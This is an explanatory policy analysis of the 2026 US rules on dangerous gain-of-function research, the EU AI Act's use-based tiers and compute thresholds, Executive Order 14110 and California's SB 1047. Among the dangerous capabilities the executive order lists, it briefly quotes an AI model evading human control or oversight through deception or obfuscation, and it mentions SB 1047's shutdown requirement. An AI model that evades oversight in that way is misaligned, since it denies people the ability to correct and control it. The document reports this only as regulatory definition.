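The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It drops the list of agents but keeps the seven outcomes from 2012, including greater harm, transmissibility, resistance and altered host range, with two main changes. Disrupting immunity or a vaccine now counts even with a clinical or agricultural justification, and the outcome on eradicated or extinct agents now covers all such agents, not only listed ones.

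A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. A list of known pathogens could not have covered them. Some scientists fear they could threaten all life on Earth, while others doubt that a ban is needed yet.

A "biological agent" is now any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food or equipment, or damage natural resources. UCLA (2026) tells its scientists that the policy applies to all biological agents. Bread mould qualifies, as does a phage (a virus that infects only bacteria). Altering a phage so that it kills more kinds of harmful bacteria counts as altering its host range. Every earlier test would have missed the mousepox experiment of 2001, but the virus meets the new definition of an agent and the experiment meets the outcome concerning vaccines.

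Because the policy covers so many agents, separating dangerous projects from harmless ones depends almost entirely on a second condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The word "could" sets no minimum probability. The policy defines these consequences as substantially negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and lost trade in a farm commodity. The effects can include an "information hazard", so a published method may count even if the organism never leaves the laboratory.

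### "DGOF" and "potential DGOF"

The policy divides research that meets the condition on consequences into two classes. Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes, and no federal agency may fund it. *Potential* DGOF research "could potentially result in" one of them, and an agency may fund it once an independent board confirms that it is not DGOF.

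The line between a review and a ban therefore depends on the difference between a substantial risk and a possible result, and the policy defines neither phrase. It defines "has the potential", almost word for word as the 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated", but that phrase appears in the passages on when universities must set up a committee and when scientists must stop work, not in the definitions of what is reviewed and what is banned. If a project has a 10% chance of making a virus more transmissible, one reader could reasonably call the risk substantial and treat the project as banned, while another could send it to the board for review.

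Another footnote complicates the ban by stating that the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures "should be weighed against" the possible harm. This weighing is part of the definition, so a scientist may have to compare benefits and risks to find out whether the work belongs to a class that the government says is never worth the risk. The policy also permits potential DGOF research after review, yet its definition of the plan that a university must write for such a project bars the plan from setting out a way to carry out research of either class.

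Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A proposal loses the exemption if it includes plans to make an organism designed on a computer.

### Attestation, review and penalties

Before applying for federal money, every life scientist must now decide whether the proposed work is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to the answer in writing. A university official certifies the application. If the scientist thinks the work may be either, the scientist and the IRE must complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before submitting the proposal.

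A single government-wide board reviews potential DGOF projects that an agency wants to fund. The board should give its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the papers, "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days in an emergency or for reasons of national security. It must publish its members' names and an annual report. Both requirements address complaints about the P3CO review group, whose members HHS had kept secret. The funding agency still makes the final decision.

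The 2026 policy's most useful change is to referral, the old framework's weakest point. The board may audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations, which are scientists' statements that their work is not covered. Suppose scientists file 10,000 of these in a year and 20 are wrong. An audit of 25% would examine 2,500 and should include about five of the 20, giving the government its first estimate of how much dangerous work goes unreported. But the policy sets no minimum, so a board that audited nothing would also comply.

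A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may treat a scientist's violation as the university's own. Agencies must also make compliance a material condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains money by a false statement.

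These penalties also cover dangers that nobody foresaw. A scientist whose work turns out to meet the definition of DGOF must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and "failure to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research" is punishable. The 2007 definition of DURC protected scientists who missed a danger that their field did not yet understand. Under the 2026 wording, a team like the mousepox researchers would have one day after getting its result to recognize what it implied for smallpox.

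Other provisions depend on who does the research and where. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, even if the experiment is harmless, and may fund work in other countries only where oversight is adequate. The ban on DGOF covers only federal money, but a university that receives federal money must also check its privately funded projects and report any DGOF or potential DGOF work every year. An interagency group will consider how to regulate private research more broadly.

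### Which deadlines the agencies have met

Counting from July 20, the agencies had until October 18, 2026 to set up the review board and until November 17 to publish guidance for institutions and a list of foreign entities of concern. Universities have until January 16, 2027 to establish their committees. The text's opening section gives departments 180 days for the guidance, but a later section gives them 120. NIH's July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses 120.

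The October and November dates have passed with no clear public sign that the agencies met either. They may have met them anyway, since an agency can set up a board before announcing it. Whether they did matters most to the scientists whose work stopped in 2025, because the suspension ends only when both the guidance and the board exist. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed their projects as paused.

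### Two experiments under four tests

Two examples show how much the definitions have changed. In one, virologists pass H5N1 bird flu between ferrets to find the mutations that let it spread through the air, as the two teams did in 2011. In the other, microbiologists grow tuberculosis bacteria in the presence of a drug that doctors already use, to find the mutations that make the bacteria resistant. Hospitals could then test patients' bacteria for those mutations and avoid prescribing a drug that will not work.

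| Test | H5N1 transmissibility | Tuberculosis drug resistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 dual-use policy | Covered; fundable with a plan for managing the risk | Not covered, because the bacterium is not on the list |
| 2017 P3CO framework | Departmental review if officials expect a virus highly transmissible and virulent in humans; fundable | Not covered, because resistance is neither transmissibility nor virulence |
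| 2024 policy | Category 2; departmental review; fundable | Not covered, because a footnote excludes the bacterium from Category 1 and resistance is not a Category 2 outcome |
| 2026 policy | Banned | Depends on whether the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences" |

The H5N1 study meets every test, although under the 2017 test it is arguable whether spread among ferrets predicts spread among people. Until 2026 it could go ahead after review. In 2018 NIAID referred two real bird flu projects of this kind to the department, which found both acceptable with changes. Under the 2026 policy the study is almost certainly DGOF, because its purpose is to increase transmissibility and a pandemic is an obvious societal consequence. The scientists could avoid the ban only by redesigning the experiment or persuading reviewers that its value for countermeasures outweighs that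 risk.

The tuberculosis study is outside the first three tests, and outside the 2024 policy for two reasons. The 2026 policy covers all agents, and the study deliberately seeks resistance to a useful treatment, so whether that policy applies depends only on the consequences. The scientists could argue that tuberculosis spreads slowly, that doctors have other drugs, that resistant strains already arise in patients, and that the work helps to treat those patients. An official could answer that a resistant strain is harder to cure if it escapes, and that the word "could" in the policy requires only a possibility. The scientists seem to have the better argument, but after the suspensions of 2025 they would be rash to rely on it.

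The middle class, potential DGOF, does not help them much either. It is meant for projects that might produce one of the seven outcomes, and this project sets out to produce one. If the consequences are serious enough to count, the study is DGOF and banned; otherwise it falls into neither class and needs only a negative attestation. The board might be asked to decide whether they are serious enough, but its power to approve potential DGOF research would not help a project that is plainly trying to make resistant bacteria.

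### What compliance has cost

Measured costs consist almost entirely of counts of projects and lengths of delay.

| Rules | Recorded effect on research |
| --- | --- |
| 2014 pause | 21 projects affected, ten of them later exempted |
| 2017 framework | Four referrals by 2024; two approved with changes, one funded without the enhanced-pathogen work, one refused |
| 2024 policy | No public count |
| 2025 order | 40 projects suspended and still paused in September 2026 |
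| 2026 policy | Too early to measure |

The two bird flu grants had the longest documented delay of any individual projects. Their gain-of-function work stopped in October 2014, and NIAID released the money in 2019, more than four years later. The pause caused most of that delay, since the department received both projects in 2018 and the review took no more than about a year and a half. The 2025 suspensions are shorter so far but affect more projects. If all 40 projects had stopped by the end of July 2025, they had lost a combined 43 years or so of project time by early September 2026. That is probably an upper estimate, because researchers may have stopped only one experiment in some projects.

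Abandoned projects are harder to count. The 2014 pause stopped 11 studies that received no exemption, and some of them probably never resumed. Nobody has counted the scientists who dropped an experiment before applying.

Evidence on staff time and money is weaker still. Published surveys or accounts that isolate what institutions spend on these rules are hard to find, and the 2026 policy lists new duties without estimating their cost. The comments on the 2013 draft offer only predictions. Eight respondents expected that a wider scope would harm research, while one institution that already had broad reviews in place expected no extra burden.

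A university that submits 1,500 life sciences proposals a year would spend 1,125 hours on attestations, or about two-thirds of one full-time job, if each proposal's attestation takes the scientist 30 minutes and the certifying official 15. If one proposal in 50 also needs an initial analysis, and each analysis takes 20 person-hours, that adds 600 hours. Under the 2024 policy, committees did this kind of work only for proposals that an agency was considering for funding. The 2026 policy requires the initial analysis before submission, so if agencies fund one proposal in five, about 480 of the 600 hours go to projects that are never funded. All these inputs are guesses, and a university could replace them with real figures after keeping records for a year.

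On these assumptions, paperwork is a much smaller burden than stopped research. The penalties may be a larger burden than either, because they give scientists a reason to report or abandon work that the policy was never meant to cover. A scientist might see a 20% chance that the board would disagree with a negative attestation, and expect the board to audit a quarter of them. The chance of being found wrong would then be 5%. If that led to the maximum ban of 60 months, the expected loss would be three months, about the same as the 90-day review for a declared project. Anyone less sure than this would expect to lose less time by declaring the project, even if they believed the rule didn't apply. Agencies may well be lenient about honest mistakes, which would weaken the effect, but the policy doesn't guarantee leniency.

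Universities are also preparing for a new NIH biosafety policy. NIH published a draft in August 2026 to replace the guidelines it first issued after the Asilomar meeting. Some of the same people will have to carry out both this policy and the pathogen research rules, so it will be hard to tell later how much of the cost came from each.

### Supporters and critics of the 2026 wording

The government argues that the earlier rules were complicated and left too much to judgement. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says the policy turns "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". NIH's *White House Releases New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences* (2026) emphasises "independent, top-down assessments". The argument for independence is strong, because the P3CO framework left so much to the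 institutes that funded the research. A government-wide board with the power to audit is a reasonable response.

There is also a good argument for dropping the list of agents. A test of consequences covers a new organism from the start, without anyone having to amend a list. In Senate testimony on the 2024 policy and its predecessors, Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, said that policy seldom moves as quickly as science, so oversight needs to be flexible.

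The claim that the standard is clear is much weaker, and some of the people who doubt it wanted stricter rules. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a Society of Environmental Journalists page, quotes a *Science* report in which Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, said the "error bars" for how officials might apply the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He had praised the 2024 policy for its clarity. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that the new policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research connected with infectious disease. Her claim about motive is hard to test, but the tuberculosis suspensions make the effect believable.

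Microbiologists' main objection is to the ban. The American Society for Microbiology supported the NSABB's plan for wider review in 2023 but opposed this policy, arguing that shutting down such broadly defined research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) made a similar prediction. Nobody has yet measured any such loss, and the policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. How officials apply the footnote about countermeasures will determine whether that assurance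 protects the basic research behind those products.

Agencies could address much of the criticism by issuing guidance that defines "substantial risk" and gives examples of experiments that do and don't meet the definition. The guide to the 2024 policy included such examples. This time the Executive Office of the President must approve each agency's plans before they take effect, which may keep the agencies consistent but also gives them less freedom to narrow the definition themselves.

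## 2021 to 2024: the EU AI Act, from intended uses to general-purpose models

In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law that sorted AI systems mainly by their purpose. This was nearly the opposite of the approach in the American pathogen rules, which gave little weight to what a scientist was trying to achieve. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the proposal as focused on the "specific utilisation" of AI systems. Lawmakers then spent much of the next three years deciding what to do about models that have no specific use.

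### The four tiers

The 2021 proposal divided AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Systems covered | Examples | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | A short list of practices | Social scoring by public authorities; subliminal manipulation that causes harm | A ban on sale and use |
| High-risk | Safety components of products that already need outside checks, and listed uses in eight areas | Software in medical devices; tools that screen job applicants | Duties before and after sale |
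| Limited risk | Systems that talk to people or produce realistic fakes | Chatbots; deepfakes | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | Spam filters | No new duties |

Most AI products belong in the bottom row, which the proposal left unregulated, as eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* notes. The eight areas in the high-risk row are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and the courts. The Commission can add a use to the list without a new law, but only within these areas. A list of uses has much the same weakness as a list of pathogens, because officials can't list a use that nobody has thought of.

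### A hiring tool and a chatbot

The tool that scores job applicants is high-risk because its provider, the company that puts it on the market, sells it for a listed use. Before selling it, the provider has to identify the risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the tool so that it keeps logs and a person can overrule it. For nearly all the listed uses, the provider then certifies its own compliance without outside inspection. The employer, as the "deployer", has to follow the instructions, assign a competent person to supervise the tool, and tell applicants that it is in use.

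The final Act added an exemption from the high-risk duties for systems with a listed use that perform only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, much as American scientists now attest that their own experiments are harmless. It must record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The hiring tool can't qualify, because it profiles people and the Act always treats listed systems that do so as high-risk.

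A general chatbot is in the limited-risk tier. Its provider describes it as an assistant for writing and answering questions, which is not a listed use, so the provider's main duty under the tiers is to tell users they are talking to a machine. If a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into the chatbot and asks for the best ten, a wrongly rejected applicant is no better off than one rejected by the hiring tool, even though nobody sold the chatbot for hiring. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point out that a deployer who changes a system's purpose can legally become its provider. The recruiter's firm could then owe all the duties of a software maker, including documenting how somebody else's model works.

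### The case for regulating uses

The best argument for this design is that harm depends on the setting. A program that ranks films may be technically almost identical to one that ranks job applicants, but mistakes in ranking applicants can keep people out of work, which is much more serious than a poor choice of film. A rule based only on the technology would have to treat the two programs alike.

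Existing authorities also understand uses better than models. Employment courts have decided discrimination cases for decades, and bank supervisors already examine how lenders judge borrowers. The Act uses this knowledge by putting financial supervisors in charge of most high-risk AI in banks.

A use-based rule can also put each duty on whoever can prevent the harm. The hiring tool's vendor can check whether the tool scores women lower than men with similar records, and the employer can have someone read a sample of the rejected applications. The company that trained the underlying model can do neither, and may not know that its model is part of a hiring tool.

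Wang and Barocas recommend that regulators generally choose their targets by application and consequence. Their argument depends on a distinction between predictive AI, which developers train for one task, and generative AI, which can do many. A predictive system is comparatively easy to test, because the developer can hold back some of the data, run the system on it, and compare the answers with known outcomes. The test has a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and another evaluator can repeat it. Hiring systems are harder to test, since an employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, but the evaluator still knows what the system is supposed to predict.

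Wang and Barocas also argue that regulating a specific technology encourages people to switch to another. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA, the technique that the Asilomar scientists debated in 1975. They say seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may pose comparable or greater risks. The example is better evidence that a rule about method can exempt a product with similar risks than that regulation caused the switch, which it supports only weakly because plant breeders had been using radiation for decades before these laws existed.

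### Why general-purpose models did not fit

All these arguments depend on somebody knowing what the system is for, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't. Wang and Barocas give the example of one model that can write children's stories, legal documents and computer code. These uses raise quite different worries: the stories may be unsuitable for children, the legal work may breach client confidentiality, and the code may have security holes.

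Under the 2021 design, lawmakers had two poor ways to handle a general-purpose model. They could have counted only the purposes named in the developer's documents, but then a developer that named no high-risk purpose would have almost no obligations. Counting every possible purpose would have required the developer of a writing assistant to assess the risks of its use in hiring, exam marking, border control and policing before releasing it.

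The duties couldn't simply move to the deployer either. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model usually reaches the model over the internet and sees only its answers. It can test the model on CVs, but it can't examine the training data or find out why the model prefers one candidate. The developer may also change the model after the firm has tested it.

Courts might not fill the gap either. Liability usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and Wang and Barocas note that the law does not hold telephone makers responsible for crimes arranged by phone. When one company has trained a model and another has adapted it, their contributions are hard to separate afterwards, so an injured person may face expensive litigation just to find out whom to sue. Wang and Barocas still think that developers should bear some responsibility, because developers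 control the core of the system and there are few of them.

### From the 2021 draft to the 2024 text

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, both had to agree on the law. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, circulated a draft under which supplying a general-purpose system would not by itself bring a company under the law.

The Council had changed its position by December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It now proposed extending the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that somebody might put to a high-risk use, and left the details to the Commission. But it exempted any provider whose instructions excluded all high-risk uses, as long as the provider acted in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. In most cases, the wording of the instructions would still have determined whether the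 requirements applied.

In June 2023, Parliament departed from the intended-purpose approach by proposing duties for the developers of "foundation models", large models that other products build on, regardless of how those models were used. Developers would have had to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them before release. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected that binding rules would hold back European companies, and proposed codes of conduct instead. In December, negotiators agreed on modest duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

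The modest duties mostly address the deployer's lack of information. A developer must keep technical documentation, give firms that build on its model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission later issued guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a copy of a Commission announcement, describes the test as more than 10^23 training operations and an ability to generate language.

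An amendment in 2026 went further for finished systems such as chatbots. If another firm turns one into a high-risk system, the original provider must disclose the original system's known limitations and failure modes and give the firm technical access for testing, or risk a fine. The original provider is exempt if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not become a high-risk one. This exemption is close to the Council's idea of 2022, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to qualify for it.

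### Models with systemic risk

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that the Act's rules bind American companies that want to operate in the EU. Those companies train many of the models in this class.

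The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, rights or society as a whole. In principle, evaluators identify high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with the most advanced ones, but in practice they rely mostly on the presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

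The Commission can also designate a model that it judges to have equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) reproduces the criteria. They include:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
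- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The last two are unrelated to what a model can do. There is a reason to include them, since a mediocre model with millions of users could spread a mistake widely, but they mean the class is based less purely on capability than its name suggests.

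A developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must prove that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments poorly substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the class. A developer whose model the Commission has *designated* can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

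Suppose a company finishes a model in late 2026 using 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the model scores well below the leaders on every benchmark. The company could fairly argue that the definition no longer describes its model, but it would still have to notify the Commission and make its case. The word "exceptionally" would also fit poorly if dozens of companies were in the same position.

### Where computation predicts capability badly

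Developers commonly estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations, just under the Act's threshold of 10^25. The estimate does not show whether this model is less capable than a larger one above the threshold, since the smaller model might have been trained on much better data.

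Training compute is easy to calculate in advance, and a high threshold spares small developers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros, which few universities or start-ups could spend on one model.

The measure goes out of date mainly because methods improve. Suppose each year's improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds. An ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would then take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the threshold.

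Whether the EU should worry about missing that model depends on whether danger is relative or absolute. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so by that definition it is correct to leave out a model that only matches the best of 2023. The European Commission says the class may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation" to more advanced models. This is reasonable if defenders do adapt, for example by using newer models to repair the software flaws that older ones can find. It is less convincing for an ability that defenders cannot quickly counter. If a 2023 model had been able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a cheap copy in 2026 would be just as dangerous, and more people would have it.

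Under the relative definition, a fixed threshold mainly produces false positives. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to one, and tens of models were due to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission can change the threshold on its own. An internal note had made reviewing it a priority for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), but the official text of July 27, 2026 still gives 10^25.

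Other failures come from what the count covers. The European Commission counts computation developers use before release to improve a model, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. It does not count the extra reasoning a model does when someone uses it, which is the gap Ansari pointed out. Specialised programs, such as the drug-discovery program that listed toxins, are outside the class however dangerous they are.

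The Act's computation threshold covers only general-purpose models, so it avoids a problem that Wang and Barocas fairly raise about such thresholds in general, that they can also catch harmless work such as climate modelling. Wang and Barocas accept technical proxies under three conditions: rules about use are demonstrably impractical for the risk, the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Help with building biological weapons arguably meets the first two, since by the time a regulator could identify the use it might be too late to act. The case for a proxy would be much weaker for a model that the Commission designated mainly because it had many business customers, since regulators could deal with those customers' uses directly.

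### What applies in December 2026

The EU wrote the AI Act's use-based duties first, but most of them will be the last to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties, the first of which were due to begin six days later. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates, and the table adds the original dates for the postponed duties.

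| Rules | Start date |
| --- | --- |
| First set of prohibitions | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic content | August 2, 2026; generators already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks |
| Prohibitions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
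| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

The European Union said the delay was mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Both problems stem partly from the design of the high-risk rules, which cover many kinds of product in 27 countries and require different tests for each kind. The systemic-risk rules, which are based on capability, cover a small number of companies and have a single enforcer, the Commission's AI Office. That probably made them easier to start, whether or not they are a good way to find dangerous models.

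The high-risk requirements therefore won't apply to the hiring tool for another year, though laws on discrimination and data protection still do. The delay may last longer, because a vendor that lawfully sells even one unit before December 2, 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements until it makes a significant change. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even where an update would make the tool fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

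Enforcement for general-purpose models has begun. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office can demand information or access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn. It prefers to start with technical discussions, and most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice on how to comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models.

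### A capability test among the prohibitions

The 2026 amendment also added a capability test to the Act's prohibitions, the tier where purpose had mattered most. The new prohibitions cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An app sold for undressing people in photographs is prohibited because of its intended purpose.

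A general image generator has no such purpose, but its provider also breaks the law if the system lacks reasonable safeguards against such images and its capabilities or other features make them a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Deployers are liable only if they use a system *for the purpose* of making the forbidden material.

This is more precise than a computation threshold. It applies to small models as well as large ones, and a provider can keep a powerful image generator on the market by adding filters and training it to refuse. It also suits this harm unusually well, because a tester can ask for a forbidden image, look at the result and repeat the request. It is harder to check whether a model would help someone build a weapon. However, testing can itself cause harm, because a tester who succeeds has produced illegal material.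 The amendment's preamble therefore recognises legitimate testing as a possible defence for child abuse material, where national law allows it.

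## 2023 and 2024: early American proposals to regulate AI by capability

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, while EU negotiators were still arguing over general-purpose models. The order described particular things a dangerous model might be able to do, much as the Fink report had described dangerous experiments, whereas the EU later defined its top class by comparison with the most advanced models.

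### The dual-use foundation model

The order's official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), creates a class called the "dual-use foundation model". A model in this class has learned from broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in many contexts. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or somebody could easily modify it so that it did. The order gives three examples of such performance:

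- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The definition introduces its list of abilities with "such as", so an ability nobody had thought of in 2023 could still count. A model also counts even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous ability, so the definition depends on capability rather than propensity.

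The phrase "could be easily modified" widens the class to include models that do not yet have the ability. It works much like "reasonably anticipated" in the pathogen rules and has a similar gap, because the order does not specify how much money or skill an easy modification may take.

### The reporting duty

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies developing these models, or showing an intent to, had to describe their current and planned training. They also had to report who held the finished model's weights (its learned parameters), how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people try to find flaws and draw out harmful behaviour.

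The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet written guidance for such tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software flaws, self-replication and a few other subjects. This requirement did not oblige them to do any testing.

Nobody could apply the definition to a model that did not exist yet, so the order used computing power as an interim proxy. Developers had to report models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, or at least 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so a list of clusters would have helped officials look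 for undeclared training runs.

The order sensibly set a separate threshold for biology, since some subjects need less computation than others, but it was still far too high to cover many specialised tools. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) estimated that RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting protein structures, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations to train. That is about 1/270 of the biological threshold and would have cost about $10,000. The program has 130 million parameters, so it also falls well short of the order's "tens of billions". Moulange and colleagues knew of no recorded attempt to cause harm with such tools, but a more dangerous successor could easily stay below both limits.

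These provisions required companies to report information but not to get permission. A company could have reported that its model gave real help with biological weapons and then released the model.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later, another order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). A June 2026 order created a category of "covered frontier models" but kept government oversight voluntary (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The 2026 order encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

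### California's SB 1047

California came close to requiring safety tests. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed it that August. The bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a new version of such a model if further training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

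Some duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, it had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
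- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

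This structure resembles that of the 2012 pathogen policy, but it replaces the list of agents with computation and cost, and the listed effects with a judgement about catastrophe. The developer made that judgement itself, but had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) told developers that if their tests found no extremely hazardous capabilities, "you're in the clear". This summarized the draft fairly at that stage, but a weak test could miss such capabilities, so the requirement for repeatable records mattered.

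Opponents objected to regulating models at all. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that regulators should regulate applications rather than technology, and that no developer could guarantee that nobody would use its model to do great damage. An August 2024 letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, criticized the bill for addressing hypothetical risks and predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the requirements "not onerous", partly because of the $100 million minimum. Wiener cut the bill back on August 15, dropping the penalty for perjury and a proposed state regulator called the Frontier Model Division (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*).

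### The veto and the sponsors' reply

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or involved critical decisions or sensitive data. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The EU's tiers are based on the same argument that harm depends on the setting.

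Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the public might feel safer than it was. A legislature that accepted this objection would look for a better measure of what models can do, rather than focus on where people use them, as his first objection suggested.

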